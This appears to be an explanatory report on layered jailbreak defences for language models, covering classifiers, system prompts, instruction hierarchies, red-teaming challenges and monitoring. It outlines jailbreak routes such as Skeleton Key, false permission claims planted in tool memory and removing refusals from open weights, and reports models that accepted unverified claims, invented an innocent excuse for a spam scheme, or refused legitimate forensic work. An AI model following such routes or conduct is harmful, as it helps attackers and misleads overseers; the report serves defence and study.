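# Layered jailbreak defences: input classifiers, output classifiers and the detection of repeated probing

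## What are layered jailbreak defences, and whom are they meant to stop?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own servers and offer them to the public over the internet. They train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or ransomware, but some users try to get that help anyway. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its provider meant it to refuse. Layered jailbreak defences are checks that a provider combines so that an input that gets past one still has to get past the others. They include the model's trained refusals, written instructions to the model, separate classifiers that read inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts over time.

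Providers layer several checks because each one misses some jailbreaks. In early 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by machine, and 86% of them worked on a Claude model protected only by its refusal training. Adding classifiers cut that to 4.4% (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The research paper behind those numbers, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but little gets through the stack unless the holes line up.

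### Why a universal jailbreak is worse

A narrow jailbreak gets an answer to one question or one type of question. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful questions in a domain, so whoever has it in effect has a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks for three reasons, all concerning non-experts. A non-expert who cannot check a chemistry answer needs a method that works reliably. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the method has to work on nearly every question along the way. The answers also have to be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough for a novice to complete a technical procedure.

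Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects that someone trying to make such a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and it treats a publicly available universal jailbreak as the most important danger. It acknowledges some doubt about this, since a person might extract a plan in one short session and carry it out without further help. Its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough, and a narrow jailbreak could do serious damage in those cases.

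What a jailbreak lets an attacker do can matter more than whether one exists. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict classifiers against cyberattack work. Within days, researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says "That restriction was bypassed within days". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak minor, because weaker models already on the market could do the same things, and says that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both descriptions fit the facts. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence for that claim.

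Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It has four axes: breadth (the number of distinct attack tasks on which one technique works); how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools; how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack; and how easily an attacker can find it.

### One question, five layers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but should not explain how to make a Schedule 1 chemical, a substance on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

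The first layer is the model's refusal training, which the provider carries out before release. It takes effect as the model answers, with the whole conversation available to it. The model will nearly always decline a plainly worded harmful request, but it may comply if the request is made through a jailbreak. OpenAI tests this layer with the production safeguards off, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The layer can also weaken unexpectedly between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant. Customers would not have encountered the problem, because the variants with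 full production safeguards had refused throughout.

The next layer is the system prompt, the text that the provider or a developer places before the user's messages to tell the model how to behave. A school might use it to instruct the chatbot to act as a chemistry tutor and not discuss weapons. A provider can change it immediately, without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes automatically adding instructions to it when a classifier suspects that a user is trying to produce spam or malware. But the system prompt works only if the model follows it, and a jailbreak may stop the model from doing so.

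The input classifier is a separate model that judges the user's message before or while the main model answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calls such a classifier a guardrail model, meaning one that only decides whether a piece of content is safe. It can stop the chemistry question before the user receives any reply. It judges the message without the answer, so when a question about reagents is vaguely worded, it has to estimate where the conversation is going.

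An output classifier judges the answer, often while the main model is still writing it. The one that Sharma and colleagues built updates a score after every token (a word or part of a word) to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the text once the score passes a set limit, so the user may see only the first few lines. This layer can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. It does worse with a disguised answer, which can look harmless when read without the question.

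For that reason Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running this classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so the company put it in a cascade, where a smaller classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to the exchange classifier. The smaller classifier is a probe, which reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) instead of its text. Companies train classifiers of this kind largely on artificial examples written to match a list of permitted and forbidden content.

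Account monitoring is the last layer and covers the most activity. The four earlier layers deal with one conversation, while monitoring can connect a question blocked on Monday with forty rewordings of it by Thursday, or with similar questions from other accounts. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the provider can use slower and stronger classifiers, and people can review what they flag. The provider can then warn the user, close the account or tighten the earlier layers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. But monitoring after the fact cannot take back an answer the user has already received.

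Detecting repeated probing also requires records, but some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts or answers after processing them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, in public beta since November 2026, that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

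### Who tests the limits

Very different people can send these layers much the same text. Some are merely curious. They have heard that chatbots can be tricked, try a few things and give up, and a refusal is enough to stop most of them. In a week-long public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, 339 of the 13,960 participants got past at least one of the eight questions. This gives a rough idea of how many people get further, although the cash prizes will have attracted more serious contestants.

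Safeguards can also stop professionals doing legitimate work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security weaknesses in the engineer's own product. It found and fixed one before the safeguards stopped it. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, provide an identity document and give up any data retention exemption. Biologists have a similar problem, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. In its notes on the severity scale, Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful security work can look alike, and that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that has only the text cannot check either. Providers therefore vet some customers and give them looser safeguards.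 The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for example, lists "trust-based access" alongside training and monitoring.

Security researchers try to break the defences and report what they find. Authorised attempts are called red teaming, and Anthropic's 2025 programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in the weapons domains. In the logs, a good red teamer looks like a persistent attacker, because both are blocked repeatedly and change their method each time. Registering with a programme lets the provider tell them apart, so a researcher who doesn't register could be mistaken for an attacker.

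The remaining attackers have a goal. One may be a lone person with a basic science education who wants step-by-step help, while others are organised groups. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in late 2025 in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, and adds that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar operations. Organised groups are more likely to be adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to the defence.

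Anthropic built its weapons safeguards mainly to stop unskilled attackers, who would have to use a jailbreak someone else had made. It claims less protection against skilled attackers. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and aims to make working jailbreaks slow and resource-intensive to produce and likely to be noticed.

### How to describe a detector's mistakes

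Whether a defence can stop the attacker and leave the other three alone depends on its error rates. The examples in this table all use one imaginary detector. It checks 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are attacks. It flags 78 of the attacks and 99 of the 9,900 harmless conversations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The share of real attacks that the detector flags | 78 of 100, or 78% |
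| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags | 99 of 9,900, or 1% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are real attacks | 78 of 177, or about 44% |
| Base rate | How common real attacks are in all traffic | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Threshold | The score at which the detector flags a case | It flags everything that scores 0.8 or more |
| Stateless detection | Judging each request or conversation alone | It blocks today's question, unaware of yesterday's |
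| Stateful detection | Also using what the detector has seen before | It flags the account at the fortieth rewording |

This detector wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but more than half of its alarms are false. That share grows as attacks become rarer.

The recall and false-positive rate come from a real system, in which Zhang and colleagues had Claude assess each of its own conversations right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages leave out any attack that the stronger classifier also missed.

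Attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals that an attacker eventually reaches, so each figure needs a label. The 4.4% in Anthropic's test is a share of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, sixteen attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but the two measures still differ enough to explain why OpenAI also reports results by attacker budget, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of tries. The difference also explains the interest in stateful detection, which can act before the sixteenth try.

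A provider chooses the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request. Lowering it stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests from students, programmers and doctors. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model.

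A better classifier can ease this trade-off because it separates the scores of harmless and harmful requests more widely. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests but gives no figure for those it misses, so outsiders can see the gain for users but not how much security was lost, if any.

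### Where the defences end

All five layers depend on the provider running the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, where the original provider has no classifiers and no account to monitor. Refusal training is part of the weights, but it can be removed. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, list further training, direct edits and disabling safety mechanisms among the options open to someone with full access. Stealing a closed model's weights would have the same effect, and Anthropic lists this among the routes an attacker might take.

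./techtipsy, the engineer whose security work Claude Code cut short, argues that criminals simply use open-weight models with the refusals stripped out, so the safeguards mostly get in the way of honest people. This argument is hard to answer for work that an open-weight model can do equally well. Anthropic's own tests found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report and produce the same demonstration. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the guarded model has, and the number of those depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

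## Why is an instruction in the system prompt not enough?

The simplest way to try to keep a chatbot from discussing weapons is to write "do not discuss weapons" in its system prompt. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that developers rely on system prompts for output format, personality, content policies and safety measures. They found that models often overlooked a relevant rule or failed to resolve a conflict between the rule and the user's request, and that the techniques of the time could not make system prompts robust. Models have improved since then, but the difficulty comes from the way they take in text, which has not changed.

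### The rule and the request arrive together

Before each reply, the provider's software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each part begins and who it came from. The language model computes each token of its reply from the whole sequence.

Ordinary software keeps its rules separate from users' requests. A bank's rule that only the account holder may see the balance is written in program code, and nothing a customer types into a form should change that code. A language model has no such separation. The system prompt and the user's message both make some replies more likely and others less likely. A rule in the system prompt usually prevails over a conflicting request, but this isn't guaranteed.

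The markers are meant to show the model whose words are whose, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output) and trained probes to identify the role from the model's internal activations. The words were the same for every role, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the right markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as the user's.

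Inside the model, the style of a passage mattered more than its label. The gardening test used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers found a similar pattern in other models. Nobody outside the big labs can run such probes on closed models.

### Skeleton Key

Microsoft gave an early public demonstration of the problem in June 2024. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (Russinovich, 2024) disclosed a jailbreak that used several messages to get a model to treat its safety guidelines as amended. The model would then answer direct requests on subjects such as explosives and bioweapons, adding only a warning. Microsoft tested the jailbreak that April and May on seven models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and all seven complied fully.

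GPT-4 complied with the testers' request only when they put it in the system message, which the users of most GPT-4 products could not edit. Microsoft took this as a sign that separating the system message from the user's text gave some protection.

Microsoft recommended four layers to its customers: an input filter to block malicious messages; a system prompt with clear instructions, including one to resist attempts to undermine the safety rules; an output filter to catch harmful answers; and abuse monitoring to spot recurring misuse. Microsoft pointed out that the monitoring runs as a separate AI system, which keeps the attacker's instructions from influencing it. Two and a half years later, providers still use much the same layers, although the classifiers have changed a lot.

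### Training a model to rank its instructions

GPT-4's resistance suggested that a model could learn to give system text more weight, an approach usually called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. The developer is a company that builds a product on the model, and a tool's text might be a web page the model has looked up.

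Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking exactly. Start with every possible reply, and go through the roles from the most trusted to the least. Each role's instructions permit some replies and rule out others. If at least one reply satisfies this role and all those above it, keep only such replies. If none does, ignore this role's instruction. In symbols, where B is the set of replies still allowed and C the set that role *i* permits:

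B*ᵢ* = B*ᵢ*₋₁ ∩ C*ᵢ* if that set is not empty, and B*ᵢ* = B*ᵢ*₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system prompt requires replies in English. If a user asks for a poem, the model follows both instructions by writing the poem in English, but if the user asks for an answer in French, the instructions conflict and the model still answers in English.

This definition makes no exception for persuasive messages, but the model only learns to approximate it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The tasks were deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could grade them and a failure would mean the model had followed the lower-ranked message. A second model acted as the attacker. It wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the current version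 of the model being trained, and used the score to revise it, up to a fixed number of tries.

A model can do well at this by refusing everything, so the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the average robustness score rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

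Guo and colleagues applied the full training to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system prompt included a safety policy, the training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model did not improve on conflicts between system and developer instructions, getting 86% right both before and after training.

They then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success, and let them refine each attack. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Only 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained model worked, but people made 52 attempts per task on average.

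So the training makes the model break its rules much less often, but doesn't rule it out. The model is more likely to keep its rules on messages like those it practised on, and an attacker can look for messages unlike them. The researchers showed this in a further experiment by freezing the trained model and using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and rose during training.

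Other groups have tried to build the instruction hierarchy into the network. One method listed in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds a learned signal to every token to show whose text it belongs to. Explaining the hierarchy in the model's prompt is much simpler, but according to the same paper, the 2025 benchmark IHEval found that this helps little.

### How often models keep their rules

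The broadest recent measurement is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security. *IH-Benchmark* ran 499 tests, five times each, on 32 model configurations. In each test, a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system prompt. Some requests were blunt, such as asking the model to say a forbidden word. Others were indirect and could easily have come from an honest user, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the forbidden word was "example".

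On average the models kept the rule 84.6% of the time. The average depended heavily on the kind of rule:

| Rule in the system prompt | Average share of tests in which models kept it |
|---|---|
| Stay on permitted topics and keep to a permitted stance | 93.8% |
| Use a tool only on permitted targets | 91.5% |
| Keep to a required format or wording | 84.5% |
| Do not disclose certain information | 82.0% |
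| Do not use certain tools | 71.0% |

The result also depended on the model. Among the twelve that the researchers report in detail, GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B only 60.4%. Newer models are available and may well do better. But each test was a single fixed message with no retry after a failure, so the figures are weak evidence of how a model would fare against a persistent attacker.

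Models averaged 78.3% compliance on a shared set of tests with a plain statement of the rule, and 93.2% with firmer wording that added instructions to ignore attempts to override it. A third version also dictated the exact refusal, and the score dropped to 85.0%. To pass with that version, a model had to give that refusal as well as keep the rule, so the drop may not mean that models broke the rule more often.

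*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports a similar gain in a hiring experiment. An unauthorised user asked four models that were screening job applicants to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. The models complied 65% of the time, but 6% of the time with a complete ban on changes to the instructions.

These rules all had a clear boundary. "Do not help with anything dangerous" is harder to follow, because the model first has to work out which requests are dangerous. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether a better prompt helps models tell the difference. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each in three versions from vague to very specific.

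They used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve. Discriminability, *d′* = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, *c* = −½[z(H) + z(F)], works like a classifier's threshold. For a given *d′*, a higher *c* means that the model refuses fewer requests, both safe and unsafe.

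Changing the prompts from vague to very specific lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, so the models refused more. Discriminability, which measures how well the models tell unsafe requests from safe ones, rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could be due to chance. A model with exactly these average scores would go from refusing about 75% of unsafe requests to about 80%, and from about 5% of safe ones to about 6%. The choice of model affected discriminability far more than the wording of the prompt did.

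The study tested the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the finding is based mainly on ten open-weight models. It is still consistent with the HiddenLayer result. A well-written prompt can make a model follow a clear rule, but it does little to help the model recognise a harmful request, and a jailbreak usually works by making a harmful request hard to recognise.

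Real system prompts are also messier than test prompts. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of the research, cites studies that found instructions became less effective over long conversations and output became less stable with more guidelines. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes a benchmark with up to twelve levels of priority, on which the best of 13 models scored 42.7%.

### What real attackers typed

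All these studies used invented attacks. In August 2026 Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of real ones. It draws on prompt logs from the machines of hackers who used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed these logs online by accident.

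Talos found that attackers could usually get past the models' safeguards just by claiming to have permission, and it found no sophisticated tricks. Attackers said that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. The models often accepted this without further checks. Some attackers wrote the claim into the tool's saved memory, so that it applied to every later session. Others divided risky work among several sessions.

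In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail scheme asked a model whether the scheme was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own service, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers. In another case, someone asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test defences on a home network. The model began to object when the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but by then it had finished the basic tool.

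Models sometimes refused. One asked for a link to the bug bounty programme or a written agreement before it would test a company's systems. At other times, repeating the words "bug bounty" was enough to make a model resume. After repeated refusals, one attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

Cisco Talos describes individual cases but gives no overall success rate, and its sample consists of attackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed. It also uses "guardrails" to mean all of a model's protections, so the cases don't test system prompts alone. They are still relevant to any rule that depends on who is asking. A system prompt may say "help with security testing only if the user has permission", but the model can judge that only from what the user types.

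A user's typed claim to have permission is weak evidence because anyone can make it. If 95% of honest testers and 95% of attackers say they have permission, the claim doesn't help the model distinguish between them. A more capable model would face the same problem, since the text doesn't show whether the claim is true.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) shows that a model can come to accept an unproven claim about a user's identity. The researchers told five models, "I am your developer", and all five rejected the claim. They then asked each model to design a test of the claim. Claude declined. ChatGPT asked questions but said the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the researchers as their developers, though no evidence had come from outside the conversation. In this small experiment,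 being accepted gave the researchers no extra access. Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity has to come from a separate security system and that a model's own verdict should never change what a user may do.

Many such claims are true, so distrusting all of them would be a poor solution. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how, during a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. This is why providers check the identity of security professionals outside the chat.

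### What a system prompt does well

A system prompt works for most users, who are not trying to break anything. When the user's request did not conflict with the rules, the models in the HiddenLayer tests passed 96.6% of the time. Even when there was a conflict, they stayed on an assigned topic in 97.1% of tests and avoided disparaging remarks that the prompt had ruled out in 96.4%. A shop can therefore use a system prompt to keep its assistant polite and on the topic of shoes. A classifier would be poorly suited to this because it can block a reply but cannot write a better one.

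A prompt can also get a model to use judgement it already has. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reports that models could recognise that a request breached research integrity when asked directly, yet sometimes helped with such requests anyway. Telling them in the system prompt to consider the norms of responsible research before answering made them refuse more of these requests.

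The other advantage is speed, since changing a prompt needs no retraining. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI published prompts that developers could use to adjust its habits, such as stopping to ask a question when the user might expect it to continue. A provider that learns of a new jailbreak can put a warning in the prompt while it prepares a better fix. The warning may not work for long, and Hong and colleagues note that the effect of safety prompts depends heavily on their exact wording.

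A system prompt is weakest against a user who wants to defeat it, because the attacker is targeting the same model that has to apply the rule. Adding a second check helps, even if it uses the same model. In OpenAI's red-teaming exercise, one version of the defence used the same trained model twice, first to answer and then to read the conversation and judge whether the answer had followed the instruction hierarchy. The attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%.

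## How do input and output classifiers work?

A separate classifier can have a much narrower job than the main model because it does not answer the user. It reads text and scores how likely that text is to be harmful. An attacker can still word a message to mislead it, so its developers have to train it on disguised requests as well as plain ones. Sharma and colleagues described in detail how they did this, and Anthropic still updates its classifiers in much the same way.

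### From written rules to training examples

The method starts with a plain-English list, called a constitution, of what the classifiers should block and allow. For instance, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the published example, which deals with chemical weapons, the blocked content covers obtaining the most dangerous chemicals, producing them and turning them into weapons.

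The permitted side is much longer. It lists ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, and everyday subjects such as gardening. It also lists harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make counterfeit money, which these classifiers let through and leave to other safeguards.

To turn the rules into training data, the researchers used a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude that answers everything because it was not trained to refuse. This model wrote questions in every category, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

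The researchers then expanded the set automatically. They translated the examples, reworded them, varied the system prompts and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. These changes preserve the meaning, so the original labels still apply, and the new versions train the classifier to recognise disguised content. In a separate experiment, classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained with more of these changes.

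Finally, they added ordinary harmless questions and answers collected by contractors. Harmless data reduces needless refusals and also helps to catch attacks. A classifier that is unsure about school chemistry gives it fairly high scores. The provider then has to raise the threshold to let students' questions through, which also lets more attacks through. Adding the examples written from the permitted list to a training set that already included the contractors' data improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%.

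### Training and the choice of threshold

Both classifiers are language models. For the version meant for real use, Sharma and colleagues started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it was before its training as an assistant. Starting from the finished assistant gave worse results. The researchers suspect that the finished assistant has already learned what to treat as harmful, so it may classify every discussion of explosives as dangerous, for example, even though these rules concern only chemical weapons.

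The input classifier receives the conversation inside a template that describes the task and ends with an unfinished sentence, which it is trained to complete with the right verdict. The output classifier has an extra layer, called a value head, that produces a score at every token. The unfinished sentence was more accurate for outputs too, but the researchers chose the value head because it made checking an answer simpler while the main model was still writing.

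The researchers tested many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and could wrongly flag at most 5% of WildChat's single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, they could add at most 5 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

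### Stopping an answer midway

Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, so the output classifier checks the answer at every token and can stop it at any point. If the classifier checked only complete answers, which averaged about 600 tokens in a sample of Claude.ai traffic, users would either have to wait for the full text or see all of it before it was checked.

Training teaches it to judge the whole answer from the part written so far. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *pₜ* be the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens that *y* is 1. For an answer of *T* tokens, training reduces this total:

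L = λ · L(next token) + the sum, from *t* = 1 to *T*, of BCE(*y*, *pₜ*)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The first term continues training the model to predict text, and λ sets the weight of that term.

In training, the label "harmful" applies to the whole of a harmful answer, including any harmless opening. Many harmless answers open in the same way, so the classifier does best by giving a low score at first and raising it once the text starts to become dangerous. It learns to predict whether an answer will become harmful, and can sometimes stop the answer before the dangerous part.

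One high score is enough to end an answer, even if the next score would have been low. The training takes this into account. If *sₜ* is the raw score at token *t*, then

*pₜ* = (1 − ω) · *sₜ* + ω · (the highest raw score so far)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By then the classifier is being trained under the same rule that applies in use, where a brief false alarm has a lasting effect. Using the highest score from the beginning can make training unstable, because only one token in each answer affects what the classifier learns.

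Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the output classifier stops answers early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. For each answer that the output classifier had stopped, a language model judged the part that the user would already have seen. It found harmful content in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, in addition to the 3.3% that the system did not block.

The software around the classifier also has to work correctly. During testing, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer, which made it appear that one person had found a universal jailbreak.

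### The prototype and the version for real use

Anthropic tested two systems built in this way, and their results are easy to mix up.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Model used for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | 183 active red teamers over two months | 10,000 machine-made jailbreak attempts |
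| Result | No universal jailbreak | Successful attempts fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Extra compute | High | 23.7% |

For the prototype, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, and told them how the system worked. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants each sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The researchers estimate that the group spent 4,720 hours on the task, but they report "over 3,000 hours" because the 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417.

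An automated grader compared the detail in each answer with that in the helpful-only model's answer. None of the 113 jailbreak reports reached half that detail on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. When the grader required about the same detail as the helpful-only model's answers, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant managed six by combining several reports. These scores may overstate the attackers' success, since some of the best-scoring answers gained points simply by being very long.

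Sharma and colleagues later replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of layers. Only 16% succeeded against the helpful-only model, which had no safeguards, because testers had often changed the meaning of the question while trying to disguise it. Refusal training reduced the success rate to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

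These results are impressive, but a system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic will stop many attacks even if it is bad at recognising them, and it refuses too much for any provider to offer it to the public.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read weblog, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Testers did find partial jailbreaks. At least 30 reports contained half the detail on the easiest question, and four did on the hardest.

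How much this matters depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues made a rough calculation for a process in which every step has to succeed. They assume that someone with an unguarded model gets each step right 95% of the time. For the guarded model, they use the best tester's record, a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. They assume a full answer gives the same 95% chance of getting the step right, and a half-detailed one gives a 50% chance. The chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

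The attacker's chance of success falls from about 8% to about two in a million over 50 steps, but only from 77% to 27% over five. Willison's objection is therefore much stronger for short tasks than for building a weapon from nothing. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts, while a real attacker can ask follow-up questions and try again.

The later version had to use little enough compute and be accurate enough for everyday use. The researchers tested it with known jailbreak methods, new ones found inside Anthropic, and changes to prompts such as translation, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept only prompts that worked on the helpful-only model. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer and at least two distinct harmful topics. No single method got answers to all ten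 questions.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 real conversations and was not statistically significant, although it was larger for questions about chemistry. The 23.7% in extra compute is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices for each model and the average length of real inputs and answers. Anthropic has since reduced the extra compute to about 1% with a second-generation system.

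The researchers also applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons rules. The resulting version wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the replayed attacks than the prototype had. But people had designed those attacks to beat the prototype, and they might have done better if they had targeted the new version.

### The public challenge

In a public challenge in February 2025, participants tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions in turn, while classifiers guarded it against requests about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, the 339 people who passed at least one question together held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

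No participant passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another came close but had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question. The other two used methods that did not count as universal under the rules. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could otherwise have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those people found. However, a well-funded group could spend far longer than a week on an attack. The challenge showed that a universal jailbreak was possible,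 and that finding one took skilled people several days even with instant feedback.

### General guard models

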